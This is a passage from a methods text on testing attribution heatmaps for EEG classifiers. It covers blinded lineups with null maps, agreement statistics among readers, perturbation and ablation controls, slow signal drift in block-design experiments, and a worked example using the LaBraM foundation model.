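Atrey and colleagues found claims of both kinds in the papers they surveyed. In one paper, the researchers had noticed that two game states differed only in the displayed score, and they used the heatmap to check whether the agent was reacting to the score. In another, a heatmap led researchers to propose that an agent in a racing game was reading the time of day from the background colour and preparing for the next race. Claims of the second kind are a good source of ideas, but researchers cannot confirm a claim with the same map that suggested it. Preregistration, which means publicly depositing the dated plan before anyone sees the maps, lets outsiders tell the two kinds apart.

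When experts can recognise the relevant features, they can mark what they expect directly on the recording. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares experts' markings on heart recordings with attribution maps. One of its measures is intersection over union, the area that both marked divided by the area that either marked. If an expert marks ten stretches of a recording and the map highlights eight, including six of the expert's ten, the score is 6/12 = 0.5. The score depends on how strong an attribution must be to count as highlighted. The paper calls its cutoff "optimal", and a cutoff chosen to fit the markings will inflate the score. The paper also reverses the signs of attributions for healthy patients, so that evidence for "normal" counts as a match. The cutoff and the treatment of signs therefore both belong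 in the plan. Even then, a high score shows that the map is plausible but doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model.

### Fixing the maps and hiding the rest

The plan should specify one attribution method that has passed the checks described earlier and one way of averaging and colouring the maps. It should also specify how many single-trial maps the readers will see and how a computer will draw them at random, including maps from trials the model got wrong.

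Laboratories can also use lineups to choose the display. In *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs*, Hofmann, Follett and colleagues (2012) consider one design better than another if more people find the real data with it. A laboratory could compare coloured dots with flat-coloured cells this way on simulated EEG, before anyone has a stake in the outcome.

People reading the maps should not know the task, the class, the model's name, its accuracy or whether it was right on a given trial. Müller's review showed that people tend to believe a highlighted feature matters if the prediction was correct. Map readers do need to know the attribution method, because a blank area means different things with different methods. If their job is to name a source, they also need the electrode names.

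An experienced reader may work out the task anyway. Two spots at C3 and C4 will make most EEG researchers think of hand movements, and they will then know what to expect. Asking all readers to guess the task before they are told shows how often this happens. It also helps to mix in maps from other tasks and from models with a known shortcut, so that readers cannot assume every map comes from a successful model of hand movements.

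Someone who saw the maps while making them cannot read them blind. A person working alone can still use a script to hide the real map among null maps before looking at it. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) recommends this as the default for plots of a statistical model's errors, and the free R package nullabor sets it up.

### The lineup

In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed the lineup, named after the police procedure. A computer places the real plot at random among null plots, usually 19, which are made in the same way but from data without the pattern in question. A reader who has never seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different.

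If the real plot is no different from the others, the reader picks it with a probability of 1/20 = 0.05. If K readers choose independently, the probability that at least x of them pick it is

$$P(X \ge x)=\sum_{i=x}^{K}\binom{K}{i}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-i}$$

If five readers guess, the probability that nobody picks the real plot is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, the probability that exactly one does is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.204, and the probability that two or more do is about 0.023. A single success among five readers is therefore weak evidence, since at least one reader will pick the real plot by luck about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are more likely when there are fewer plots. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) opens with six coloured maps of cancer deaths in Texas, only one of them real, so a guess has a one in six chance of being right.

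Buja and colleagues argue that readers do not have to say in advance what they are looking for, because the procedure tests their whole way of finding patterns. A reader who tends to see meaningful clusters everywhere will see them in the null plots too. The question should therefore be general, such as "Which map is most different?", and readers should give a reason for their choice.

A published plot based on gene activity in the brains of 48 wasps separated four types of wasp into neat groups. In her lecture slides *Data Visualization* (Cook, 2015), the statistician Dianne Cook uses a lineup to check a plot of this kind. She placed one made from 40 of the measurements among plots in which the wasps had random type labels, and the real one looked no different. With so many measurements for so few animals, the method could find a view that separated almost any four groups. A deep network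 with thousands of inputs and a few hundred EEG trials has at least as much freedom to separate arbitrary groups.

Buja and colleagues also suggest a warm-up, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which people look only at null plots and note what they see. An EEG reader could go through 20 null maps and count how many they would have called "motor activity". If they count six, a motor pattern in the real map is weak evidence that the model uses the motor cortex. This reader sees a motor pattern in about 30% of null maps, so even if they always saw one when the model used the motor cortex, they would see it at most about 3.3 times as often (1/0.3) as on null maps.

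### Lineups compared with conventional tests

Li and colleagues tested lineups on a problem for which good numerical tests exist. Statisticians plot a model's errors to see whether it has missed a curve in the data or whether the errors spread out unevenly. The researchers simulated both faults at various strengths and showed the plots in lineups to 443 people, who made 7,974 judgements. The table shows how often each approach reported a problem, for the data sets on which the comparison was fairest:

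| Simulated fault | Conventional test | Lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

With one exception, the conventional tests found every fault that the lineups revealed, along with many weaker ones that people did not notice. Li and colleagues consider missing these weaker faults an advantage of lineups, because a fault too small to see is often too small to matter. That is reasonable for checking a regression model, but less so for EEG heatmaps, because a shortcut can affect a model's answers while changing its map only slightly. The real map may therefore still contain information even if readers fail to pick it out.

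In an experiment that Majumder, Hofmann and Cook published in 2013, summarised by Li and colleagues, people reading lineups were about as good as a standard test at detecting whether one variable influenced another. When contaminated data broke the test's assumptions, people outperformed it by a wide margin. Lineups are useful for patterns that nobody has managed to express as a number. A claim such as "30% of the relevance falls on C3 and C4" is already a number, and comparing it with the same number from null models takes less work and is more sensitive than asking readers.

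Lineups don't require experts either. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, combined data from ten online experiments with more than 2,300 people. For a lineup of average difficulty, their model predicts that a young American woman with a graduate degree will find the real plot 37.7% of the time, compared with 33.6% for one whose education ended with high school. The difficulty of the lineup mattered far more than the reader's age, country or education. With practice, people became faster but not clearly more accurate. A laboratory can therefore recruit people who know nothing about EEG to read the lineup and leave its specialists to name the source.

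### Why readers of the same lineup are not independent

The figure of 0.023 assumes that each reader is equally likely to pick any of the 20 maps. But one null map may have a bright spot by chance that leads every reader to pick it. In the extreme case, all readers pick whichever map is most striking. If the real map is no different from the others, it will be the most striking one time in 20, and all five readers will then choose it. Their unanimous choice therefore has a p-value of 0.05, the same as a single reader's, whereas the formula for independent readers would give 0.0000003.

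Real lineups lie in between. In an example from Majumder and colleagues, 12 of 72 people picked the real plot. The formula for independent readers gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and the researchers' corrected value is 0.0077. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked the real plot. The formula gives about 0.001, and the reported p-value is 0.0171. Both results remain significant at the 0.05 level, but a smaller group of readers would leave less margin.

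Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, correct for this by letting some null plots be more eye-catching than others. The probability of picking each plot comes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α, and a small α means that a few plots attract most of the choices. An example in the documentation of *vinference*, a software package for planning such experiments, arrives at an α of about 0.1. With that value, the chance that at least two of five readers pick the real map by luck is about 0.064 instead of 0.023, and the chance that at least three do is about 0.031. A lineup shown to five readers should therefore count as a success only if at least three of them find the real map. Li and colleagues estimated the correction for their own plots by including 36 lineups made up only of null plots.

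Showing each reader different null maps also helps, because one odd null map can then mislead only one person. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, recommend this because a random draw can always include a null plot more extreme than the real one. The readers are still not fully independent, since they all see the same real map, which may be striking by chance. If every null map requires a newly trained model, this can also take a lot of compute, and one compromise is to draw 19 maps at random for each reader from a pool of 40.

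### Readers who always see something

The standard lineup has another weakness, according to Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*. It always contains a real plot and usually forces people to choose, so it cannot distinguish a sharp-eyed reader from an eager one. They recommend adding lineups in which no plot differs, allowing the answer "no difference", asking how confident people are and rewarding good decisions. Researchers can then calculate a reader's sensitivity:

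$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the reader reports a difference when there is one, the false alarm rate is how often they report one when there is none, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. One participant in the data Long and Kay analysed had a hit rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.31, which gives a d′ of 1.16. Someone who reports a difference 75% of the time whether or not there is one would have the same hit rate but a d′ of zero. Two other participants were about as sensitive as each other with most colour scales, but one usually answered "no difference" and the other usually picked a plot.

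The same calculation works for identifying sources. If the sample includes maps from models known to use eye movements and maps from models that cannot use them, a laboratory can check whether its specialist can tell the two apart or reports eye movements in both.

The data came from an experiment by Reda and Szafir on colour scales, in which 59 people looked for the odd one out among four plots. People were most sensitive with a rainbow scale and least sensitive with shades of blue. They raised the most false alarms with a scale running from cool to warm colours, which resembles the blue-and-red scales common for signed attributions. The plots showed simulated clouds of points as coloured fields, not EEG data, but the result is a good reason to include some lineups without a real map.

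### Choosing the null maps

A lineup can only answer the question built into its null maps. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe shuffling as the most common way to make them, because it breaks the link between two variables and leaves each of them otherwise unchanged. For a trained network, there are several things to shuffle or replace:

| Comparison maps come from | What the comparison models lack | If readers find the real map |
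|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Everything learned in training | Training changed the map |
| Models trained on shuffled labels | The link between recordings and labels | The map reflects something related to the labels |
| Models retrained on the real labels from new random starts | Nothing | The map is unusual, and the pattern may not be stable |

A comparison with random weights is the easiest to set up because it requires no training. But almost any training changes a map somewhat, so passing the comparison is weak evidence for a particular claim.

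Models trained on shuffled labels are usually the best comparison for a claim about the task, but it matters how the labels are shuffled. If some drivers in the drowsiness recordings were sleepy most of the time and others hardly ever, a model could score well by identifying the driver. When a researcher shuffles labels across all drivers, the null models cannot use this shortcut, and the real map may differ from theirs only because the real model uses it. Shuffling within each driver's recordings preserves how often each person was drowsy, so the null models can use the shortcut too. A difference between the maps is then more likely to come from signals that change as a driver gets tired.

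Viewers can also recognise null maps by their faintness. A model trained on shuffled labels often responds weakly to new recordings, so its attributions may be tiny, and on a common colour scale only the real map would be vivid. Scaling each map by its own maximum is therefore better for a lineup, although a common scale is right for most other comparisons. Li and colleagues also advise removing axis labels, text and legends or making them the same on every plot.

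The claimed pattern should appear in every map from a retrained model, so these maps are not null maps. The laboratory hopes that readers will fail to find the published map among them. This check is necessary because networks that perform equally well can work differently. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, reports that models of similar accuracy can produce strikingly different maps, with examples from skin cancer and bone fractures. However, a failure to find the published map is weak evidence of stability if only a few people looked, and the lineup should include a numerical comparison of the maps.

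### What a successful lineup leaves open

Suppose the real map from a model for imagined hand movements is mixed in with 19 maps from models trained on shuffled labels. All five readers pick out the real one, and say they chose it because of two strong spots at the temples. This is convincing evidence that the map contains something related to the labels. But the spots are more likely to come from sideways glances than from the motor cortex. The lineup can't distinguish between these causes, because it only tests whether the pattern can be told apart from chance.

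This limit follows from the design of lineups. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Colour Blinded by the Noise* that lineups leave out context so that people can see patterns without interference from their prior beliefs. But a reader needs context to name a source. It is therefore best to run a lineup without electrode names first, then show specialists the names and have them choose among the written explanations, still without knowing the task or the model. "Cannot tell" should be one of the options, since the map may fit several explanations equally well.

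The readers' reasons for choosing a map are worth checking against the claim. If the plan predicted a highlight at the back of the head and readers picked out the real map by highlights at the temples, the prediction failed even though they chose correctly. If they picked it because it looked smoother than the others, the difference may only be that the laboratory averaged more trials for the real map.

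### How far the readers agree

Two specialists have read 100 maps separately and decided for each whether it shows an eye artefact or something else:

| | Second reader: eye artefact | Second reader: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: eye artefact | 60 | 10 |
| First reader: something else | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80% of the maps. Because each of them says "eye artefact" 70% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for EEG experts, is

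$$\kappa = \frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table also shows that they agree on only 20 of the 40 maps that at least one reader attributed to something else. A paper that claims to have found brain activity would depend on those maps, so it should publish the whole table along with kappa.

Kappa measures whether the readers agree, not whether they are right. Suppose both learned in the same laboratory that any highlight near the forehead comes from the eyes. If only 30 of the 100 maps came from models that use eye movements, the readers were wrong about at least 30 of the 60 maps on which both saw an eye artefact, and kappa is still 0.52. Adding a third reader from the same laboratory would probably raise confidence without correcting the error. Maps with a known answer help more, because a laboratory can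 count mistakes only on these.

As noted earlier, agreement between attribution methods is not evidence of where a signal came from. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) combined the channel rankings from five methods for a model that detects depression. Several frontal, temporal and posterior channels ranked highly with more than one method. The paper rightly treats this result as an estimate that depends on the methods, not as an established sign of depression in the brain.

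### After the reveal

Once all the readings are in, the person who prepared the maps discloses the task, the models and the null maps. Readers will want to revise some answers, and a few revisions will be improvements, for example when a reader learns that the participants had pressed a button. The laboratory should keep both the original and revised answers and base its main result on the originals.

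At this point, someone may also notice that F8 is bright on nearly every map and suspect glances to the right. Buja and colleagues warn against seeing a pattern in a plot and then "confirming" it with a statistical test on the same data. If someone noticed F8 because it was unusually bright, a test on that data will naturally find that it is unusually bright. The plan for the next set of recordings should include a test of this suspicion.

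## Testing a reading by changing the data

A reading is testable if it predicts what will happen when someone changes the data. In the game Breakout, heatmaps often light up around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and many people concluded that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, moving the tunnel should also move the highlight.

Atrey and colleagues tried this in a version of the game that let them place every object. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right in that scene, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The highlight still did not follow the tunnel consistently. Its strength depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which should hardly affect an agent that had learned to recognise tunnels in general.

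The agent may still aim at tunnels in some positions. The test also measured only the highlight, not where the agent sent the ball, so a map that failed to highlight some tunnels would have given the same result.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the researchers also measured the agent's behaviour. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to navigate. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, but the highlight on the score stayed much the same. Changes in the highlight and changes in reward correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly marked the score as important, but its brightness did not show how much a particular change would hurt the agent's performance. A test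 of an EEG heatmap reading should therefore measure the model's output as well as the map.

Some readings fail when checked against the original data, before anyone changes it. In heatmaps for the game Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on their brightness.

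### Choosing a change that separates two readings

Changing the data is useful only if the rival readings predict different results. The invented model from the beginning subtracts the signal at electrode F8 from the signal at F7 to decide which hand a person is imagining moving. One reader thinks it uses glances at the marker on the screen, and another thinks it uses movement planning in the frontal lobes.

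| Change | If the model uses glances | If the model uses movement planning |
|---|---|---|
| Show the "left" marker on the right, and the reverse | Its answers reverse | Its answers stay the same |
| Set F7 and F8 to zero | It can only guess | It can only guess |
| Retrain without F7 and F8 | It may recover by using other electrodes | It may recover by using other electrodes |
| Subtract eye signals measured beside the eyes | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays about the same |
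| Make new recordings with spoken instructions and no marker | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays about the same |

Moving the marker can distinguish between the two readings, whereas removing the electrodes, the easiest of these tests, cannot, with or without retraining the model. If a person glances right while imagining the left hand, F7 measures −20 microvolts and F8 measures +20, so the score is −40 and the model outputs "right".

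Atrey and colleagues call a change "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters something else that matters. A marker on the wrong side might confuse people and weaken their imagined movements, so a drop in accuracy would be ambiguous. A reversal of the answers would be much harder to explain this way.

### Leaving out the half second after the cue

In many real experiments, an arrow shows people which hand to imagine moving. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the brain's response to the arrow. The researchers trained each model once on recordings that began when the arrow appeared and once on recordings that began half a second later, when they expected that response to be over.

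They used two public datasets. Dreyer2023 has recordings from 87 people, of whom they kept 85, with 27 electrodes on and around the motor area. Lee2019 has recordings from 54 people with 62 electrodes across the head. In Dreyer2023, the windows ran from 0 to 4 seconds or from 0.5 to 4.5 seconds after the arrow. In Lee2019, they ran from 0 to 3 seconds or from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds. The equal lengths matter because models tend to do better with longer recordings. If the researchers had only cut off the first half second, the shorter recording could have explained a drop in accuracy.

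They tested two deep networks, DeepConvNet and REVE, and compared them with CSP-LDA, the standard tool for this task. DeepConvNet is a convolutional network they trained from scratch. REVE is a foundation model pretrained on over 60,000 hours of EEG, according to *REVE*, the paper that introduced it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained when the window included the arrow's appearance. The models had not trained on recordings from the people in the test.

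| Model | Dreyer2023 | Lee2019 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP-LDA | −3.2 | −3.3 |

The maps changed as well. With the arrow's appearance included, the maps for Dreyer2023 highlighted the first half second and the parietal electrodes P3 and P4, which lie behind the motor cortex. In DeepConvNet's maps, P3 received 18.2% of the attribution and P4 12.0%, compared with 3.7% each for an even split among 27 electrodes. With the later window, C4 (13.0%) and C3 (10.2%) contributed most, and the attribution was spread over the whole trial. In Lee2019, REVE's maps peaked at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds only with the early window, and both networks relied more on the area around C3 and C4 with the later one.

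The gain in accuracy shows that the first half second contains something that helps distinguish "left" from "right". It could be the visual response to the arrow, a glance towards it or an early motor signal. CSP-LDA provides some evidence against an early motor signal, because it measures the strength of the motor rhythms and did slightly worse with the early window.

Averaging the recordings separately for left and right arrows gives better evidence and requires neither a model nor a heatmap. When Trocellier and colleagues did this, the visual responses differed about 0.2 seconds after the arrow in Dreyer2023 and about 0.1 seconds after it in Lee2019. The differences were larger among people whose classification accuracy had changed most between the windows. The visual response is therefore the most likely explanation, but glances may have contributed, and only a separate measurement of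 eye movements could rule them out.

CSP-LDA may also be vulnerable to such shortcuts. It could hardly detect the visual response here, because it averages signal strength over the whole window and the researchers had removed frequencies below 8 Hz, where much of that response lies. Even so, when they trained it separately for each person, some of its patterns for one participant drew on P3 and P4 when the window included the arrow's appearance.

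Trocellier and colleagues also conclude that DeepConvNet used the motor rhythms with the later window. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly a map that looks as expected. In Dreyer2023, the arrow stayed on the screen for 1.25 seconds and a feedback bar followed, so participants still had things to look at during the later window. Filtering out the motor rhythms would test this reading directly. If it is right, accuracy should fall to near chance.

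Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves which movement to imagine and no arrow appears, so a model that relies on the arrow would mostly fail. In stroke rehabilitation, where instructions may still appear on a screen, such a model could reward patients for paying attention to the arrow instead of for activating the motor cortex.

### Why removing the parietal electrodes was not enough

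Removing P3 and P4, the electrodes the maps highlighted, is only a partial remedy. Trocellier and colleagues trained DeepConvNet on Dreyer2023 without P3, P4 and Pz, the electrode between them. The model reached 84.3% when the data included the arrow's appearance and 75.1% when they didn't, so the advantage shrank only from 12.6 points to 9.2.

The researchers think the reason is volume conduction, the spread of electrical signals through the head. The visual response starts in the visual cortex but reaches many electrodes, so a network that cannot use P3 can learn to detect the response at nearby electrodes such as CP3. Someone who saw only the 84.3% might have concluded that the visual response hardly mattered. Changing the window worked better because the response spreads over much of the scalp but lasts only a fraction of a second.

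The half-second limit will not suit every experiment, because the timing of the response depends on what the cue looks like. Trocellier and colleagues recommend averaging the responses for each class and starting the window only after the averages stop differing.

REVE's maps also had peaks about one second apart with all three attribution methods the researchers used. REVE divides each recording into one-second segments before processing it, and Trocellier and colleagues suggest that this could have caused the peaks, which a reader might take for a slow brain rhythm.

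Shifting the window by 0.3 seconds would test this suggestion. Peaks caused by the segments would stay the same distance from the start of the window, while peaks caused by brain activity would stay the same distance from the arrow. A shift of exactly one second would be useless because both explanations would predict the same pattern.

### Randomising the order of the trials

If a feature and the label always occur together, researchers may need new recordings to separate them. A well-known example began in 2017, when Spampinato and colleagues reported that a model could use EEG to identify the category of image a person was viewing. Six people each viewed 2,000 photographs from 40 categories, and the model identified the right category 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

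However, the participants had seen all 50 photographs of a category in a row, as one block, and the researchers had trained and tested the model on photographs from the same blocks. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is looking at, and the model could have recognised the block instead of the photograph.

Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, using the original data and recordings from six new people, who saw the photographs both in blocks and in random order.

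| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New recordings with photographs in random order | Chance |
| The same recordings, with one arbitrary label for all the photographs in a block | Nearly perfect without frequency filtering |
| New recordings in blocks, trained on one run and tested on another with the categories in the same order | Far below the within-block result, but above chance without filtering |
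| The same test with the categories in a different order | Chance |
| Original recordings, tested on a person the model had not trained on | Chance |
| Original recordings without the slow frequencies | Accuracy falls from 93% to about 30% |

The test with arbitrary labels is the most convincing. Each block contained a random mixture of categories, so a model could not have learned these labels by recognising the content of the photographs. The test on a new person is less informative, since people's brains may respond differently to the same photograph.

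*Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that a simple classifier reached 90.3% on the original data using one millisecond of EEG from a random moment while the photograph was on the screen. One millisecond cannot show how a brain response develops over time. The paper also reports that five classifiers scored between 2.1% and 3.4% on new recordings from one person, with the photographs in random order.

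A heatmap would probably not have revealed the problem. If it had highlighted the back of the head, most readers would have taken that as evidence of object recognition. Removing those electrodes could have lowered accuracy whether the model relied on the content of the photographs or on the drift. Even a lineup might have misled people, because null models trained on labels shuffled photograph by photograph could not have used the drift. Null models trained on the arbitrary block labels would probably be better, because they can use the drift but not the content of the photographs.

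Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, who created the original dataset, disagreed in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the result, but still got about 50% accuracy after filtering it out. They also tested recordings from the ten-second blank screens between blocks. They argued that if drift were enough to identify a block, models should assign a blank screen to the category before or after it. Accuracy on this test was only slightly above chance. They attributed the stronger drift in the new recordings to sessions of over 23 minutes without breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original study.

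Long sessions may well have made the drift worse. But when Palazzo and colleagues showed photographs in random order themselves, their models also performed at chance. They argue that random order weakens the brain's response. That is possible, but no experiment that separates category from time supports the 50% figure. The blank-screen test is also imperfect, since a model trained on recordings of people looking at photographs may fail on a blank screen only because the recording looks different.

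Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, tested decoding on recordings that contained no brain activity. They put EEG caps on ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had viewed 40 categories of photographs in blocks. A simple network identified the assigned category 88.8% of the time. With labels copied from an experiment on emotions, its accuracy was 88.7% when training and test data came from the same blocks, but chance level (24.7%) when they came from different blocks.

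This shows that drift alone can produce accuracies as high as those in the original study, but human EEG may still contain information about what people see. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues looked for such information by showing one man 40,000 photographs in random order. Their best model reached 7.0% accuracy, significantly above the 2.5% expected by chance. They explain the problem with the earlier experiments by saying that EEG "encodes a clock", so a model can work out the category from the time whenever the two are linked.

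Researchers still have to watch for this drift. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) also presents photographs grouped by category, but uses earlier photographs for training and later ones for testing. Accuracy was much higher for the first few test photographs than for the rest, presumably because they were closest in time to the training data. A gap between training and test data reduces this effect. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark based on recordings from animals' brains, fills that gap with the validation trials, which researchers use to tune a model. But drift can last longer than the gap, so presenting stimuli in random order is safer.

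### What removing electrodes cannot settle

New recordings are expensive, so researchers more often use ablation, removing part of the input or model and measuring what changes. Ablation can understate a feature's importance, as with the parietal electrodes, or overstate it.

If removing electrodes doesn't change accuracy, the remaining ones may contain the same information. Retraining makes this result more likely because the new model can learn to use the substitutes. Retraining therefore tests whether the task can be done without the removed electrodes. Only removal without retraining tests whether the model that the heatmap explains depends on them, but it has the problem of unfamiliar inputs described earlier.

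Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone sets a group of electrodes to zero, but returns to 79% after the model is retrained on the altered data. Either the original model used those electrodes and the retrained one uses other information instead, or the original model did worse because the flat lines were unlike its training data. Testing a model that was often trained with random electrodes set to zero would help to decide between these explanations, because its training data would have included flat lines.

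Accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. The removed electrodes may have been suppressors, which only helped the model cancel noise. Removing the forehead electrodes takes away eye signals, muscle activity and frontal lobe activity together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them the model needed.

Removing data and retraining also changes how hard the data is to learn from. When Li and colleagues reduced the original photograph recordings from 96 channels to 32, the accuracy of a support vector machine, a conventional classifier, fell from 95.3% to 83.6%. The accuracy of a small neural network rose from 62.7% to 85.6%, probably because it had fewer inputs to overfit. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading idea of what the missing channels contributed.

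Every removal needs a control set of the same size. Suppose a model loses nine points without eight electrodes near the eyes, and seven points on average without eight electrodes elsewhere. Most of the nine-point drop then comes from having fewer electrodes, so it is weak evidence that the model uses eye movements. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues used a similar control in *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*, where they compared removal in order of relevance with removal in random order.

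The control electrodes should also form a patch of the same shape. Removing eight adjacent electrodes will usually reduce accuracy more than removing eight scattered ones, wherever the patch is, because each scattered electrode still has neighbours that record nearly the same signal. With scattered controls, almost any region that a heatmap highlights could therefore seem unusually important.

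## A worked example: one EEG model, four prediction tasks

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used several of these checks in a single study. They applied AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, to the foundation model LaBraM. The model had to detect heartbeats in EEG recordings, tell left-hand movements from right-hand ones, and predict people's arousal (how excited they were) and valence (how positive or negative they felt).

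The hand-movement recordings came from a public dataset on PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings. The other recordings came from 47 people in swivel chairs who watched virtual-reality scenes, some gloomy and frightening, others peaceful. They rated their feelings throughout with a thumb on a touchpad.

For three of the tasks, the researchers compared a fine-tuned LaBraM, which started from its pretrained weights and kept learning, with a version trained from scratch and one whose pretrained weights stayed frozen. They also tested CSP-LDA for comparison. The table shows the average balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50:

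| Task | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Frozen | CSP-LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 75.0 | – | – | – |
| Left or right hand | 62.5 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Arousal | 54.6 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Valence | 55.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 55.7 |

### Heartbeats

The heartbeat task was a positive control, a test case whose correct heatmap the researchers knew in advance. In every training run, the heatmap highlighted the expected electrode, Iz, which is low on the back of the head and nearest the heart.

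A map that only followed the largest voltages would probably have highlighted the forehead, because blinks produce much larger voltages than the heart does. Blinks should still be in these recordings, since the researchers list only frequency filters as cleaning steps. The result is therefore good evidence that AttnLRP can find a signal that LaBraM uses. The main alternative explanation is that the signal comes from a pulse wave in a blood vessel under the electrode, which would arrive slightly later than the heart's electrical signal.

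The heart's signal is easy to find, though, because it is sharp, similar with every beat, and always comes from the same direction. A method that finds it may still miss a weak rhythm that varies from person to person.

### Why the colours reversed between runs

The heartbeat maps from different runs were identical, except that all the colours were sometimes reversed. One possible reason is that the model's decision depends on a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and LRP attributions add up to that score. The average map then depends on which way a run's scores lean. In this invented example, two runs classify the same two windows correctly, and Iz always gets 60% of the relevance:

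| | Score with a heartbeat | Score without | Iz with a heartbeat | Iz without | Average for Iz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +3 | −1 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Run 2 | +1 | −3 | +0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Both runs rely on Iz equally, but Iz would be red on one average map and blue on the other. A reversal therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned something different. The researchers compared the runs by absolute values, which avoids this problem but hides whether an electrode pushed the output up or down.

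### Left or right hand

In the movement recordings, a marker appeared on the left or right of the screen to show people which hand to use, and they may have glanced at it. The fine-tuned models averaged 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs. Maps from the unsuccessful models highlighted the forehead, while those from the successful ones were lopsided, with strong relevance near the temple and ear.

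The researchers suggest that the unsuccessful models relied on eye signals in a way that did not generalise to new people, while the successful ones may have used eye movements in a way that did. In the abstract, they write that LRP "unmasks" this behaviour. In the discussion, they write more cautiously that even successful models "may rely" on eye movements. The cautious wording fits the evidence better.

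*Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025) finds some evidence of glances in another widely used dataset of imagined movements, where electrodes near the eyes suggest that people blinked and looked towards the tip of the arrow that instructed them. But a cue can also affect brain activity without any eye movement. *EEG-D3* (2025) points out that paying attention to a remembered location can weaken the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, even after the cue has disappeared. A model could use this change in alpha to tell left from right without detecting a glance or a planned movement.

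### What the removal scores support

In the removal test described earlier, LRP scored 0.804 with each window's own map and 0.393 with the aggregate map, while a random order scored 0.052. Gradient times input scored 0.340 with separate maps and 0.096 with an aggregate map.

With 596 windows, the gap between LRP and the random order is far too large to be chance. The researchers replaced each removed signal with the average across all channels, which was probably close to a flat line. But the random order used the same replacement and hardly changed the output, so unfamiliar inputs alone cannot explain the result.

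The difference between 0.804 and 0.393 is harder to interpret because the separate maps ranked electrodes by how strongly they supported the decision, while the aggregate map ranked them by absolute relevance. Some of the loss may therefore come from ignoring the signs, and the rest from combining the windows.

These scores also come from only one model, the best run on the movement task. They don't show whether the forehead highlights in the unsuccessful runs were faithful, and the researchers did not repeat this test on the arousal or valence models. The result may not carry over to other models. When Ma and Wang tested LaBraM on clinical recordings, most correlations between its attributions and the effects of masking electrodes were not significant. They suggest that a model has to learn meaningful spatial patterns before a map of electrodes can describe it well.

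### Testing every electrode over 15 runs

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues then tested whether the highlights they had identified by eye stood out statistically. For each run, they calculated each electrode's share of the total absolute relevance. They compared each electrode's 15 shares with the 945 shares of the other 63, using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank higher than those in another.

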